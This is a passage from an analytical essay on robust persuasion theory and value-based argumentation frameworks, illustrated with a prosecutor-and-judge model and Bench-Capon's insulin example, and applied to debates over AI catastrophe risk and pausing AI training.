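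For a simpler example, suppose the prosecutor thinks guilt is 30% likely and knows only that the judge's prior is between 10% and 30%. The investigation with a Bayes factor of 7/3 might never lead to a conviction. When the one with a factor of 9 points to guilt, it convinces any judge in that range, so the prosecutor can count on a conviction 37.8% of the time. If the judge's prior could be as low as 1%, the investigation would need a factor of 99, and the guaranteed rate would fall to 30.7%, barely above the 30% the prosecutor would get by being completely honest. In this case, preparing for a very skeptical judge leaves the prosecutor almost no room to mislead.

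Other versions of the problem have different answers. Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025), in *Persuasion without Priors*, consider a sender who minimises regret, the gap between what the sender achieves and what they could have achieved with full knowledge. Suppose the judge's prior probability of guilt could be either 10% or 30%. If the prosecutor uses the stricter investigation, they risk a regret of 22 percentage points, because the less skeptical judge would have convicted 60% of the time on weaker evidence. The weaker investigation risks a regret of 38 points. Choosing at random, with a 63% chance of the stricter investigation, reduces the largest regret to 14 points.

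Parakhonyak and Sobolev find that a little uncertainty about the audience makes the sender more truthful, but greater uncertainty can make the sender mislead more often than a fully informed sender would. Their 2022 draft, also called *Persuasion without Priors*, describes the worst cases as those in which the sender's claim is probably true but the receiver is hard to persuade, or the reverse.

A sender may also be unsure what the receiver wants, as in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021). In the safeguard example, that would mean not knowing the threshold. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an experienced judge knows how common guilt is, but an inexperienced prosecutor does not. Similarly, some AI companies may know more than outside campaigners about how often their systems misbehave.

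Applying robust persuasion to the catastrophe claim requires first deciding which priors to include, because the standard is only as general as that set. For the safeguard with a 5% threshold, an argument needs a Bayes factor of about 44 to persuade someone at 0.12%, the median skeptic's final estimate in the adversarial collaboration, and about 526 to persuade someone at 0.01%. Perhaps no argument passes if the set includes everyone who has ever given an estimate, but a factor of 3 is enough if it includes only people above 1.7%.

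The economists' examples concern decisions such as those made by regulators and courts, and the theory is mainly advice for the sender. It could help a campaigner choose between paying for one study that might produce a decisive result and paying for several that would probably produce mildly worrying ones. A listener can't use it to judge whether the campaigner is right.

### Arguments that every audience should accept

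People who agree on all the probabilities may still disagree about what to do because they rank their aims differently. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, the computer scientist Bench-Capon treats an audience as a ranking of values and asks which arguments remain acceptable under every ranking.

Bench-Capon's method builds on a system by Phan Minh Dung, which represents a debate as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. A person should accept an argument if accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. Bench-Capon adds a value to each argument, such as life, property or equality. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience should accept it, and subjectively acceptable if only some should.

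In his main example, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from Carla's house while she is out. The debate begins with four arguments:

- A: Hal was justified, because he needed the insulin to survive (life).
- B: Taking other people's property is wrong (property). This attacks A.
- C: Hal will compensate Carla, so he has not violated her rights (property). This attacks B.
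- D: Hal should not have to pay, because nobody should die for being poor (life). This attacks C.

An audience that puts life first accepts A, because B can't defeat it. An audience that puts property first accepts C, which defeats B, so it accepts A too. A is therefore objectively acceptable. The two audiences disagree about C, because D defeats C only for the audience that puts life first.

A debate about AI can have the same structure. Suppose one person argues that governments should pause the training of more capable AI systems to reduce the risk of extinction. Another objects that a pause would delay medical cures, and a third replies that doctors and researchers can keep using existing systems to find cures. People who put survival first accept the pause because, for them, the objection doesn't outweigh the risk of extinction. People who put health first may accept it because the reply,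 which also appeals to health, defeats the objection. If these are the only three arguments, everyone should accept the pause.

That verdict could easily change. In the insulin case, someone might add that Hal put Carla's own life in danger. This argument also appeals to life, so it defeats A for anyone who puts life first. An objectively acceptable argument is therefore acceptable under every ranking of the values in a debate, but only given the arguments people have raised so far. Objective acceptability also assumes that everyone accepts all of the values to some degree. Checking every ranking is easy for two values, but five values can have 120 rankings. Bench-Capon shows, however, that most debates require checking far fewer.

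Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must put first. If Carla had plenty of insulin, for example, Hal did not endanger her, and nobody can reject this by ranking life above everything else. Similarly, if AI systems could never gain enough power to cause a catastrophe, the case for a pause fails for every audience. But nobody can yet establish whether they could. When a fact is unknown, Bench-Capon's system lets people defend either answer until observation settles the question. A pause might then be acceptable under every ranking of values, but only to people who think AI systems could gain that much power.

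This is a large gap if we want to judge arguments for the catastrophe claim itself, because the system has no probabilities, so it can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 50% chance. The system also seems to address the smaller part of the dispute, since the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied disagreed far more about causes and forecasts than about values.

The system is more promising for arguments about policy, where people weigh the dangers of AI against aims such as medical progress, as many respondents did in the CBS News poll. A researcher could list the arguments for and against a pause, record which ones attack which, and ask respondents to rank the values behind them. Koçak and colleagues' method of extracting premises and conflicts would be a useful first step, though they did not test which conclusions hold under every ranking. But *Value-based argumentation* (Atkinson and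 Bench-Capon, 2021) defines an audience by how it ranks its values, so two respondents with the same ranking would count as one audience even if one thought a catastrophe nearly certain and the other thought it nearly impossible.
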